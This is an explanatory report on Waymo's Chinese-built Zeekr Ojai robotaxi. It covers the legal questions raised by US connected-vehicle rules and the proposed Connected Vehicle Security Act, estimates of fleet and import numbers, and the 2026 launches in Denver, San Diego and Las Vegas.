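When the bureau issued the rule, Waymo said it did not expect the rule to affect the Zeekr platform. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, accused Waymo of bypassing the rule, and Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, answered that the vans leave China without connectivity, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Waymo also says that the base vehicle has no self-driving technology and that the Driver it adds in Arizona is an American system.

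If that description is accurate, it is Waymo's best legal argument. Zeekr, which sells the vans to Waymo, is clearly a Chinese company, but the sales ban applies only to connected vehicles that contain the restricted hardware or software. A van that cannot communicate with anything is not a connected vehicle, so Zeekr may sell it. Even a Bluetooth module installed at the factory would count as connectivity hardware and could undermine the argument.

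Waymo can also argue that Zeekr does not sell a completed vehicle. The rule defines a completed connected vehicle as one that needs no further manufacturing to perform its intended function, and it treats integrating an automated driving system as manufacturing that produces a new completed vehicle. Under that definition, the Ojai becomes a completed connected vehicle in Mesa, and Waymo is its manufacturer. Alphabet owns Waymo, so the ban on Chinese-linked manufacturers does not apply.

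This second argument is open to challenge. Zeekr certifies the van under the federal safety standards, and a person can drive it off the ship, so an official could reasonably conclude that it already performs the function of a car. Zeekr's role under the safety standards is not decisive, because two agencies can define a manufacturer differently for different purposes. But even if the van is complete when it lands, the sales ban applies only if the van is also connected.

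Waymo can also argue that the rule does not cover its own part in the arrangement, because the bureau describes the rule as applying to companies that sell vehicles or import them for sale, and Waymo keeps its vans and sells rides. This argument does not help Zeekr, whose sale to Waymo must still be lawful. Under the 2021 plan, Waymo was to take delivery in the United States, which would make it hard to argue that the sale happened abroad.

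Zeekr's remaining software is a smaller problem. The van still needs programs to manage its battery, brakes and doors, but the rule does not cover them because they neither connect the van to a network nor drive it, and some probably count as firmware. From model year 2030, Waymo, like every other carmaker, will have to make sure that its own modems and antennas do not come from China.

The software and sales bans start with model year 2027, so they do not cover a model year 2026 Ojai, whatever it contains.

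Waymo's reading of the rule is probably correct if its description of the base vehicle is accurate. The bureau could confirm that reading in an advisory opinion, but Peña's reported answer relied on what the vans contain, not on such an opinion.

### How the new bill would stop the imports

Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act, S. 4429, on 29 April 2026. Two Michigan representatives, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Debbie Dingell, introduced an identical House bill on 11 May, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026). Moreno described the aim as "hermetically sealing" the American market from the Chinese car industry (quoted in Car Dealership Guy's *Senate panel to vote on bill tightening U.S. restrictions on Chinese automakers*).

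The U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) would close the import route that Waymo uses. From 1 January 2027, it would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles that come from China or were designed there. The ban would apply even if a company removes the restricted technology before import or installs it afterwards.

Waymo could still argue that the base van was never a connected vehicle, so there was nothing to remove. That would be difficult to argue because the bill's definition includes any vehicle that its maker designed to communicate wirelessly, even if it can't do so when it enters the country. Zeekr designed the van as a robotaxi, which needs a network connection to receive bookings.

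The bill would still ban the Ojai if Zeekr moved production out of China, even to Sweden, where it designed the van. The bill counts a car as Chinese if China has jurisdiction over the company that makes or supplies it. It also bans vehicles from any manufacturer in which Chinese companies hold more than 15% of the equity, votes or board seats. Waymo's other choice for the same Driver, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, does not come from a Chinese manufacturer.

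The minimum civil penalty for a violation is $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Five times the $38,000 declared value of an Ojai is only $190,000, so the $1.5 million figure would apply, about 39 times the van's declared value. Each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation.

### Could Waymo get an exemption?

The bill lets an American company import banned vehicles if it uses them only for testing and evaluation. Waymo could therefore bring in a few Ojais for its engineers, but not to carry passengers.

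For anything more, Waymo would need the Commerce Department's authorisation. The department would have to find "clear and convincing evidence" that the vans pose no undue risk of leaking data or being controlled remotely. It would also have to find that they pose no risk to critical infrastructure or the country's industrial base, and no other risk to national security.

Waymo's technical argument addresses only part of this. Inspectors could confirm that the van has no Chinese modem, but not that buying thousands of Chinese vans is harmless to American industry.

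The department would then have to notify Congress at least 60 days before the authorisation took effect, and Congress could block it with a joint resolution. If the department gave notice on 1 January 2027, the authorisation could take effect on 2 March at the earliest, so imports would stop for at least two months even if the department approved them at once.

The bill would keep existing advisory opinions valid. If Waymo has one for the Ojai, the company could try to rely on it, but an opinion that the current rule allows the van does not establish whether the bill's wider ban would cover it. The department could also revoke the opinion if the circumstances behind it changed.

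### What happens to the vans already in America?

Waymo could probably keep using the vans already in service. The Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026) announced that the bill would ban the "operation" of Chinese vehicles as well as their import and sale. But the main bans in the April text do not mention operating a vehicle, so Waymo would not automatically have to take its Ojais off the road on 1 January.

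The threat to the Ojais comes from another part of the bill, which requires the Commerce Department to ban specific transactions that it finds threaten economic or national security. The bill defines a transaction broadly enough to include using a vehicle, repairing it or updating its software. The department could therefore take the Ojais off the road after writing regulations and notifying Waymo. It could also leave them on the road but ban software updates, which would be almost as serious because Waymo uses the updates to correct faults in its driving software.

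Without such an order, Waymo could keep the vans running for years. The bill's ban on Chinese connectivity hardware starts in 2030 and covers battery electronics, airbags and seat belts, but it exempts repair parts for vehicles from model years before 2030.

The position of the vans waiting in Mesa is less certain. A ban on imports does not affect them because they are already in the country, but the bill also bans the manufacture of Chinese connected vehicles and their "introduction into interstate commerce", and it defines neither term. The current rule counts installing the Driver as manufacturing, which protects Waymo by making it the manufacturer. If the bill is interpreted the same way, Waymo might not be allowed to finish a van after 1 January.

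Waymo could argue that a robotaxi it completes in Arizona is an American product. The bill does not explain how to treat a vehicle that two companies make in two countries. In August, the unofficial count at Mesa included 269 vans without sensors. If the number is similar at the end of the year, this ambiguity would affect roughly 270 vans with a total declared value of about $10 million before duty.

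The Senate's defence bill for 2027 could separately bar the Ojai from military bases. It would direct the Department of War to keep connected vehicles from adversary nations off its property (Peters, Fischer and Reinstein, 2026, *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*). Whether that includes the Ojai would again depend on how the law treats a Chinese van with an American driving system.

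### Will the bill pass?

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 22 July 2026, after an argument about carmakers other than Waymo. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, supported the bill but objected to its 15% ownership limit because Chinese investors hold nearly 20% of Mercedes-Benz, which has factories in Alabama and South Carolina. He warned that the bill would not pass the full Senate with that limit, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026).

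Cruz also considered the definition of connectivity hardware too broad. He said it would push carmakers towards General Motors batteries costing about $5,000 more per vehicle. He thought a ban on wireless communications in batteries would be enough. Moreno answered that the industry had until 2030 to adapt. The committee rejected a narrower definition by 19 votes to 9.

In September, the sponsors pressed for a Senate vote while the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington (Roll Call, *Vote on Chinese car imports bill sought as Xi meets with Trump*, 2026). By late November, Moreno was saying negotiators had resolved all the major issues, including protection for Mercedes-Benz (interview quoted in Political Wire, *Chinese Automakers Face Possible U.S. Ban*, 2026). A change that helps Mercedes, a German company in which Chinese shareholders hold a minority stake, would not necessarily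 help Zeekr.

The four sponsors announced their agreement in early December. The new version would ban vehicles "primarily designed or manufactured" in China or by a company tied to it, again from 1 January 2027, according to *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026) by IANS, an Indian news agency. IANS described the ban as covering motor vehicles, while the April text covered connected vehicles. If the agreed text makes that change, a van without a modem would still be covered, and Waymo would lose its argument about connectivity.

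Neither house had passed the bill by 4 December. Moreno expected that the House could vote the following week, according to CBT News' *Senate panel advances bill to ban Chinese vehicles*. The Senate would also have to pass it, and President Trump would have to sign it. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

If it passes in December, Waymo will have very little time. A cargo ship typically takes two to three weeks to cross from China to Los Angeles, so vans that leave in the second half of the month could arrive after the ban begins.

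### The case for a ban

Supporters of the bill make security and economic arguments. The security argument concerns what a modern car can record and how much of it someone can control remotely. In a statement from the Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026), Slotkin called Chinese cars "surveillance packages on wheels" that can send data about Americans to Beijing. Moreno told the committee that features such as remote locking and ignition could let a hostile government take over a car's steering, brakes and accelerator.

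Both dangers seem worse with a robotaxi. Its cameras film the streets all day, and its computer already controls the steering and brakes, so a hacker would not have to override a driver. One company also operates thousands of these cars, so a single successful attack could affect many at once.

The economic argument is about jobs and prices. According to the bill's findings, China exports nearly 8 million vehicles a year, about twice as many as any other country. The *Protecting America from Chinese Cars Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, promotes a separate bill. It reports that Chinese brands quickly gained roughly 15% of the Mexican market and that Canada agreed in January 2026 to cut its tariffs on tens of thousands of Chinese vehicles. Supporters argue that state subsidies let Chinese carmakers undercut American factories. They want to act before Chinese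 cars arrive in large numbers, as Moolenaar said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026).

Several carmakers welcomed the bill in May, although they wanted to work with Congress on the details. The United Auto Workers, other large unions and a suppliers' association also support it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). The carmakers have a commercial interest in keeping cheaper rivals out. Moreno also argues that if a Chinese manufacturer goes out of business, its customers lose their warranties and their supply of spare parts. Waymo faces that risk because Zeekr is the only company that builds its van.

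The economic argument applies only weakly to the Ojai. Waymo does not sell the van to drivers, and the roughly 3,200 it had imported by August equal about 0.02% of the roughly 16 million new vehicles Americans buy in a year. Each van is also subject to the tariff on Chinese electric cars, so it hardly benefits from a low Chinese price. Supporters of the argument can answer that robotaxis may eventually replace many private cars, and that keeping Chinese manufacturers out of the robotaxi business now would be easier than removing them later.

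### Waymo's reply

In *Written Testimony*, Peña (2026) told the Senate committee that Waymo was an American innovation success that began at Google in 2009. He warned that the United States was in a race with Chinese companies over self-driving cars and that a patchwork of state rules would slow American firms. Carscoops reported that Moreno challenged him, asking how that warning fit with Waymo's partnership with Zeekr.

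Waymo's answer depends on the base vehicle being separate from the Driver. On this view, the Driver is the sensitive part of the robotaxi and is American, so banning the van would take vehicles away from an American company without removing any Chinese driving software from the road.

The Ojai's cameras and lidars are part of Waymo's system and send their data to Waymo. If Zeekr has no connection to the van, it has no obvious way to receive the recordings, which is a good answer to the fear of surveillance. Someone might still steal the recordings from Waymo, but they could do so just as easily if the car were a Jaguar.

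It answers the fear of sabotage less completely, because Zeekr's own electronics still help run the van and the Driver has to send commands through some of them. Hidden code in a brake controller could work without a modem if it were set to act on a certain date or could receive instructions through Waymo's computer. There is no public evidence that the Ojai contains such code, but the current rule exempts firmware, so a van could comply fully and still have Chinese code in its brakes.

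The two risks also differ in how easy they are to check for. An inspector can take a van apart and look for a modem or an antenna. Proving that no controller contains a hidden instruction is much harder and would require access to Zeekr's source code or long tests of each component. The rule relies on companies' declarations and requires neither kind of inspection. *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (Fix, 2026), a column that opposes the vans, asked who was checking Waymo's assurances. An independent inspection would answer some of that criticism, but it would not satisfy senators who object to the van because a Chinese company builds it.

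## How far has the fleet grown since the first 100 Ojais?

Waymo had about 100 Ojais in public service in May 2026 and about 300 in August. By October it probably had between 300 and 800, well short of the thousands it expected by the end of the year. From May to October its whole fleet stayed close to 4,000 cars, nearly all of them Jaguars, while thousands of Zeekr vans were shipped to California.

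| Date | Ojais carrying the public | Whole fleet | Rides per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 0 | over 1,500 | over 250,000 |
| May 2026 | about 100 | roughly 4,000 | — |
| August 2026 | about 300 | about 4,000 | about 500,000 |
| October 2026 | no published count | 4,000–4,500 | over 500,000 |
| Goal for end of 2026 | thousands | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Goal for end of 2027 | — | 20,000 | — |

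### From employees to paying passengers

In January 2026, a few employees and their families were riding in the Ojai in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to Particle News (2026). Their driverless rides began in February. Waymo admitted the first members of the public after 28 May and required them to sign up in the app as "Trusted Testers", Quartz reported. At that time, the roughly 100 Ojais made up about 2.5% of the fleet.

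By early August, more than 300 Ojais were carrying these select riders, according to Newmobility.news. Waymo opened the van to everyone in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 19 August, as reported that day in Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026) again put the number at about 300. Passengers could not choose between the Ojai and the I-Pace, but Waymo plans to let them do so later.

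That is the last count of Ojais across the company. Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes secret (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), so any later figure has to be estimated from fleet totals. In October, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the total at 4,000 vehicles, and Herger put it at 4,000 to 4,500. If Waymo still had the roughly 3,700 Jaguars that Electrek reported in August, it had about 300 to 800 Ojais.

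The true number may be nearer the middle of that range. An observer counted about 102 Ojais at the San Francisco depot on 7 October, equal to a third of the August total, which suggests that the fleet had grown since August. But Waymo may also have more Jaguars than Electrek reported, because its recall over freeway construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles with the older Driver. With that many Jaguars, a fleet of 4,500 would include only about 630 Ojais.

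### Why the first California rides were free

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a robotaxi company's cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV approved the Ojai on 21 November 2025. Waymo already had the CPUC's permission to charge for driverless rides, but only under a passenger safety plan written for the Jaguar.

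The commission requires a company to submit a new plan if changes to its service materially affect the old one. Waymo submitted one on 28 January 2026 that described the Ojai and how passengers would use it. The filing also asked for approval to expand into more of the state, including Sacramento and San Diego. Anyone could object within 20 days, and Waymo could start charging fares as soon as the commission's staff approved the plan in writing.

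The staff had approved Waymo's previous plan, dated March 2025, within two months, but this time they took 198 days. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that the delay was also keeping Waymo out of parts of Northern and Southern California, and that the free rides could last until the end of September or longer. Rides in the Ojai were free, but Waymo kept charging for the same trips in Jaguars. Because Waymo had put the van and the new territory in the same filing, a problem with the territory would also have delayed the van.

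The commission approved both on 14 August, according to Newmobility.news, and the new territory included parts of 18 counties. Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders five days later.

The first rides in Phoenix were also free, which California's delay does not explain because the commission has no authority in Arizona. Waymo told passengers that it wanted their feedback before a wider launch, so it would probably have offered some free rides in California even with permission to charge.

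The lost fares were small. If all 300 vans had been in California and as busy as the average Waymo car, they would have provided about 37,500 rides a week. At $13.50 each, those rides would have brought in roughly $506,000, or about 7.5% of Waymo's estimated weekly revenue.

According to the filing, both cars may drive themselves in California in any rain or fog, but not on roads with "widespread snow or ice accumulation", a limit that matters for the Ojai's promised winter driving. California's permit does not apply in Colorado, but in January 2026 Waymo was not yet asking to run either car without a driver on snow-covered roads, even in a state with snowy mountains.

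### The goals for the end of 2026

Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of design, forecast in May that the company would have thousands of Ojais before the end of the year, according to Quartz. Waymo also aimed to provide one million rides a week by then. In October, people familiar with the company's plans told Semafor that Waymo planned to expand its whole fleet to 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Collins's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026).

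The goals for vehicles and rides are consistent. At 500,000 rides a week, 4,000 cars average 125 rides each. At that rate, 8,000 cars would provide one million rides a week. A fleet of 4,500 would need to average 222 rides per car to reach a million, almost 80% more than now.

Ridership has grown slowly in 2026. Waymo told the commission in January that it was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week, although other reports put the February figure at about 400,000. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the average at more than half a million by 20 October. The 4 million monthly trips in the title of Herger's September article equal about 920,000 a week, which is hard to reconcile with Stumpf's figure from seven weeks later.

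Between 28 May and 19 August, Waymo added about 200 Ojais to its public service, or 2.4 a day. At that pace, it would end the year with about 620. To have 2,000 by then, the lowest number that could be called "thousands", it would have to add 16 to 23 a day from mid-October, and to expand the fleet from 4,000 to 8,000, about 55 vehicles a day.

Powell's forecast could still come true, because Waymo has a large stock of vans. A fleet of 8,000 by New Year is much less likely. A million rides a week is also much less likely, because the current cars would have to give far more rides than they do now.

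### Where are the imported vans?

Shipping documents indicate the size of that stock. The trade-data company ImportGenius searched bills of lading, which list each cargo's contents and sender, for Forbes. It found more than 3,200 vans that Zeekr had sent through the Port of Los Angeles since 2024, including more than 2,600 in 2026. It counted only documents that named Zeekr or the van's factory code, CM1e, so the total would be higher if any shipments were described more vaguely.

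Waymo has not confirmed the number, and the documents do not name the buyer. But Zeekr has no other known American customer, and hundreds of the vans are parked outside Waymo's factory in Mesa. This is strong evidence that Waymo bought them, though it does not show where every van went.

Comparing the import total with the other August counts shows how few of the vans were carrying passengers.

| Ojais in August 2026 | Number | Share of imports |
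|---|---|---|
| Carrying the public | about 300 | 9% |
| At Mesa, with sensors | 684 | 21% |
| At Mesa, without sensors | 269 | 8% |
| Elsewhere | about 1,950 | 61% |
| Total imported | at least 3,200 | 100% |

The counts at Mesa are unofficial, and AutoTechInsight reports that Forbes's was lower, at just over 500 vehicles. Forbes may have counted on a different day or seen only part of the lot. If its count is closer to the true number, about 2,400 vans were elsewhere.

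Waymo's staff, who test Ojais in several cities, were driving some of those vans, and others were probably in local depots awaiting a launch. The rest may have been in storage or on their way to Arizona. Carscoops wrote that the split between testing, parking and waiting was "anyone's guess".

MoffettNathanson, a research firm that tracks shipping data, expects van imports to reach 5,000 by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026). Herger, citing the New York Post, put the figure at 5,100. Zeekr shipped about 370 vans a month in the first seven months of 2026 and would need to ship 360 to 380 a month to reach those totals, so the forecasts are plausible.

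Waymo may be importing vans before it can use them because Congress could ban the imports from 1 January 2027. A van that arrives in December and sits in Arizona for six months is worth more to Waymo than one it can't import. But to reach 8,000 vehicles with 3,700 Jaguars, Waymo would need 4,300 Ojais in service, about 84% of those it expects to have imported.

### What is slowing the rollout?

In August, Waymo had 684 finished vans waiting at Mesa, enough to more than triple its public Ojai fleet without converting any more, so fitting the sensors was not the immediate obstacle to growth.

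The factory matters more for the larger goals. Waymo had at least 984 finished Ojais in August, counting those in service and those waiting. To finish 4,300 by the end of the year, it would have to convert about 700 a month, seven times the average rate its Jaguar programme required. It could convert fewer if some of the vans elsewhere already had their sensors.

Waymo has said that the factory will be able to build "tens of thousands" of vehicles a year at full capacity. Even 10,000 a year, or about 833 a month, would be enough to meet the year-end goal. But in May 2026, Quartz described the factory as still scaling towards that capacity. Waymo said in 2025 that it would add an automated assembly line over time to handle larger volumes and several models at once.

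The lack of fare approval probably slowed the Ojai rollout during the summer, since Waymo had little reason to put hundreds of vans into a service it could not charge for. But it does not explain why the total fleet was still only 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles two months after the approval, and it did not prevent Waymo from adding vans in Phoenix.

Testing may have held back more Ojais. Waymo told the commission that it completes a "thorough validation process" before it runs cars without a driver in any new area. In June, it told federal regulators that the sixth-generation Driver could not yet drive on freeways by itself, so an Ojai was at the time a poor substitute for a Jaguar on a trip across Los Angeles.

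Each additional van also needs somewhere to park and charge, and someone to clean it. Stumpf says Waymo needs depot workers and remote staff who help cars in difficulty. The San Francisco depot in the October count held about 200 cars. Parking another 4,000 at once would take 20 depots of that size, although Waymo could use fewer because many cars are on the road at any time.

Waymo would also have to charge the additional cars. A car that drives 1,000 miles a week covers about 143 miles a day. At an assumed 3 miles per kilowatt-hour, it uses about 48 kilowatt-hours a day, or half of the Ojai's battery. Another 4,000 cars would use 190 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 8 megawatts around the clock. Waymo would have to get that power to sites in expensive cities, where new electrical connections can take a long time to arrange.

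It is harder to tell whether Waymo has enough customers for more cars. In May 2025, its 1,500 cars averaged about 167 rides each per week, but by October 2026 the average had fallen to 125. If a shortage of cars were the main limit on ridership, each car should have stayed about as busy. At the 2025 rate, 4,000 cars would provide about 667,000 rides a week.

The decline does not prove that demand is weak. Waymo has started service in new cities, where it needs enough cars to keep waits short before many people use the service. It also suspended freeway trips for part of 2026. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Spreading the same cars over a larger area lengthens waits, so Waymo needs more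 vehicles to expand this way even if ridership rises slowly.

Waymo has enough money to buy the 16,000 vehicles needed to go from 4,000 to 20,000. It borrowed $5 billion in autumn 2026 from lenders including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street, according to Collins. Herger put the cost of a finished Ojai at $98,000 to $115,000. At that price, the 16,000 vehicles would cost $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion, roughly a third of the loan.

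Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division contains other businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's. But if Waymo loses money on each ride, a fleet of 20,000 could increase its losses.

Depots, staff and testing are the limits that best fit the evidence from August, when finished vans were already waiting. The factory becomes a serious limit only if Waymo tries to put thousands of vans into service within a few months.

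### The Hyundai Ioniq 5

Waymo intended the Ojai to supply only part of its growth, since it had chosen the Hyundai Ioniq 5 in 2024 as a second car for the same Driver. It plans to increase production of the Ojai first and then of the Ioniq 5, according to the Miami Herald.

Nearly two years later, in September 2026, the Ioniq 5 was still in testing, Axios reported. Herger wrote in October that observers had spotted very few of them.

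The size of the order is uncertain. According to Stumpf, Hyundai has said it plans to make "tens of thousands" of the cars for Waymo. Techyes' *Is Waymo getting ready to buy 50,000 Hyundai Ioniq 5s?* relayed a report by Gasgoo, a Chinese automotive publication, that the companies were discussing 50,000 cars. At an assumed $50,000 each, the deal would be worth $2.5 billion. Longform.social treats the 50,000 as a settled order for delivery by 2028, but Hyundai's statement, though consistent with that number, does not confirm it.

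Waymo needs an order of roughly this kind to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. With 3,700 Jaguars and 5,100 Ojais, it would have 8,800. The other 11,200 would have to pass through Mesa during 2027, at more than 900 a month. If Congress bans the Ojai, almost all of them would have to be Ioniq 5s, which were not yet carrying the public in September. Axios suggested that Waymo could then send later Zeekr vans to its planned services abroad, but that would not add vehicles to the American fleet.

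### Is the Ojai replacing the Jaguar?

So far, Waymo has added Ojais alongside its Jaguars rather than replacing them. Between May 2025 and August 2026, its Jaguar fleet grew by about 2,200, from about 1,500 to about 3,700, while it added about 300 Ojais. Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace in 2024, but most of Waymo's growth since then has come from converting the last ones it bought into robotaxis.

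Waymo's use of Jaguars in a new city also suggests that it is not retiring them. On 1 September it opened Denver and San Diego with only Ojais, but it gave Tampa Jaguars, Axios reported. In Los Angeles, the Ojais run alongside the Jaguars, according to Garcia (2026) in *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles*.

Ojais narrowly outnumber Jaguars at one San Francisco depot, but this is weak evidence that they are replacing the Jaguars. Waymo could have moved Jaguars out to make room for the vans, or parked the vans beside them. Establishing replacement would take a series of counts showing that the number of Jaguars is falling across the whole city.

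The Jaguars will probably run for years. InsideEVs reported in January 2026 that they had hundreds of thousands of miles left. At 1,000 miles a week, even 200,000 miles would take almost four years, so Waymo could still be using many of them in late 2029. It may retire some sooner if the Ojai proves much cheaper to run, but it has already paid for the Jaguars and needs every car it can operate if it wants to double the fleet.

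## What became of the plans for Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego?

Ojais were carrying members of the public in all three cities by mid-September 2026, but by late November Waymo had opened the service to everyone only in San Diego.

Waymo's May plan to take the van to Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego had no firm dates. Some press reports said the launches were expected in the summer, Quartz said before the end of the year, and in August AutoTechInsight still wrote only "later in 2026". Waymo had been more specific about Las Vegas in November 2025, when it promised rides there "beginning next summer".

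In each city, Waymo first drove with a specialist behind the wheel, then carried employees without one, then opened rides to people who had signed up in the app. On 8 July, Waymo announced driverless rides for employees in all three cities and in Tampa, Florida. The rides began in Las Vegas that day and were to follow in the other cities within weeks, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*.

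### Denver

Metzger (2026) wrote in *No-mo drivers* that in July, ten months after Waymo's cars arrived in Denver, driverless rides there were still "a matter of weeks" away. Chuang reported on 21 August that Ojais had been carrying employees for more than a month, so the driverless rides probably began by about 20 July.

The public launch in Denver came sooner than some reports suggested. In *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* on 19 August, Metzger (2026) expected it by the end of the year. Waymo admitted its first select riders on 1 September.

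Waymo's public service in Denver started with "dozens" of cars covering 60 square miles, according to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026). The area runs from the junction of US 36 and Interstate 25 south to the University of Denver, and includes the main stadiums, Capitol Hill and Cherry Creek. Prentzel wrote that this was most of the city, which is true only if the airport is excluded. Denver covers about 155 square miles and its airport about 53 of them, so Waymo serves roughly 60% of the rest. Waymo was discussing airport rides but had no date for them.

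People had to sign up and wait for Waymo to notify them before they could ride, although Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported that anyone could now hail a ride. Waymo had good reason to limit demand because it had so few cars. At the company's average of 125 rides per car per week, fifty cars would provide 6,250 rides a week. Tens of thousands of people had signed up, and if there were 20,000 of them, each could ride only about once every three weeks.

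A small fleet also means longer waits. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is 1/(2√*d*) miles, where *d* is the number of free cars per square mile. With 25 free cars in 60 square miles, the average distance is about 0.8 miles, and the drive along streets is longer.

Colorado requires less of Waymo than California does. A 2017 state law lets a company run a driverless car without a special permit if its system can obey every traffic law that applies. Otherwise, the company needs approval from the state's transport department and the State Patrol. The law also bars cities from setting their own standards for automated driving, so Denver had little power to refuse Waymo. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately regulates companies that carry paying passengers. In a statement that Waymo published, Governor Jared Polis welcomed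 the launch as a step towards cleaner air.

Chuang took a test ride around Washington Park on 18 August with Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli. The Ojai obeyed the stop signs, waited for pedestrians and parked legally. Chuang thought first-time riders might be too giddy to find the trip relaxing. The van evidently handled ordinary streets in August, but a single ride with a company host doesn't show how often it makes mistakes.

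### San Diego

Waymo also began carrying its first public riders in San Diego on 1 September, after months of local opposition. The city could not stop the launch because two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. In November 2025, KPBS (2025) reported that Waymo still needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. The commission gave permission in August 2026, in the same decision that allowed Waymo to charge fares in the Ojai. A week later, Waymo was ready to start, according to *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026).

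Waymo opened the service to everyone in San Diego on 14 October, six weeks after the first rides (Waymo, 2026). On 27 October it said it would extend the service within a week to La Jolla, a coastal district about 12 miles north of downtown.

The opposition had begun in January, while Waymo was still testing. The board of the Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, voted 12–1 to oppose driverless services without local oversight (Times of San Diego, 2026). Sean Elo-Rivera, a city councilman on the board, had proposed the resolution and defended it as a way to protect drivers' livelihoods, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *MTS Board comes out against self-driving vehicles*. Jama Ali, a taxi driver, had told KPBS that robotaxis could not easily replace the conversation and advice that drivers give tourists.

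In March, a San Diego advisory board asked the city to make Waymo prove that it met accessibility standards before operating on a large scale. The board also wanted a hotline for disabled passengers and an annual report of their complaints to the City Council (City of San Diego, 2026). In Waymo's launch announcement, Julia Cardenas, who is blind and leads the local chapter of the National Federation of the Blind, welcomed a car without a driver who might turn away her dog. However, the Ojai still can't carry someone who has to stay in a wheelchair.

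On 14 September, two weeks after the launch, the San Diego City Council unanimously urged state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) noted that driverless taxis had recently made headlines for obstructing emergency crews. Elo-Rivera and councilwoman Marni von Wilpert had planned to appear that afternoon with transport workers and labour leaders, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles* (2026). The resolution was only a request to the state, and Waymo opened to everyone a month later.

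The case for local control is that city officials deal with the consequences when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, and they know which streets cause trouble. But local rules could conflict. San Diego County alone has 18 cities, and if each wrote its own rules, a car might become illegal partway through a trip.

An incident at a trolley station and a video of a Waymo car stuck on trolley tracks revived the dispute in November. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transport officials renewed their call for local control after the station incident. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) mentions the video in arguing for safer streets and better public transport, on the grounds that robotaxis do not cure dependence on cars. Waymo's crash record does not rebut that objection, because even a very safe robotaxi takes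 up road space and makes some trips empty.

The other reason was a freeway ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in other states too (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

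Passengers in San Diego, Denver and Las Vegas lost no service because of the freeway ban. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. But the ban makes faster trips between La Jolla and downtown San Diego less likely in the near future, because the department wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

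### Las Vegas

When Alvarez's July headline announced a launch in Las Vegas, only Alphabet employees could ride. Public rides began on 14 September, Chen (2026) reported that day in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*. These were Waymo's first in Nevada, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*.

Waymo was still admitting people gradually, although *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) described the cars as available to the general public. On 21 October, Waymo wrote that it would welcome more riders "before opening to everyone".

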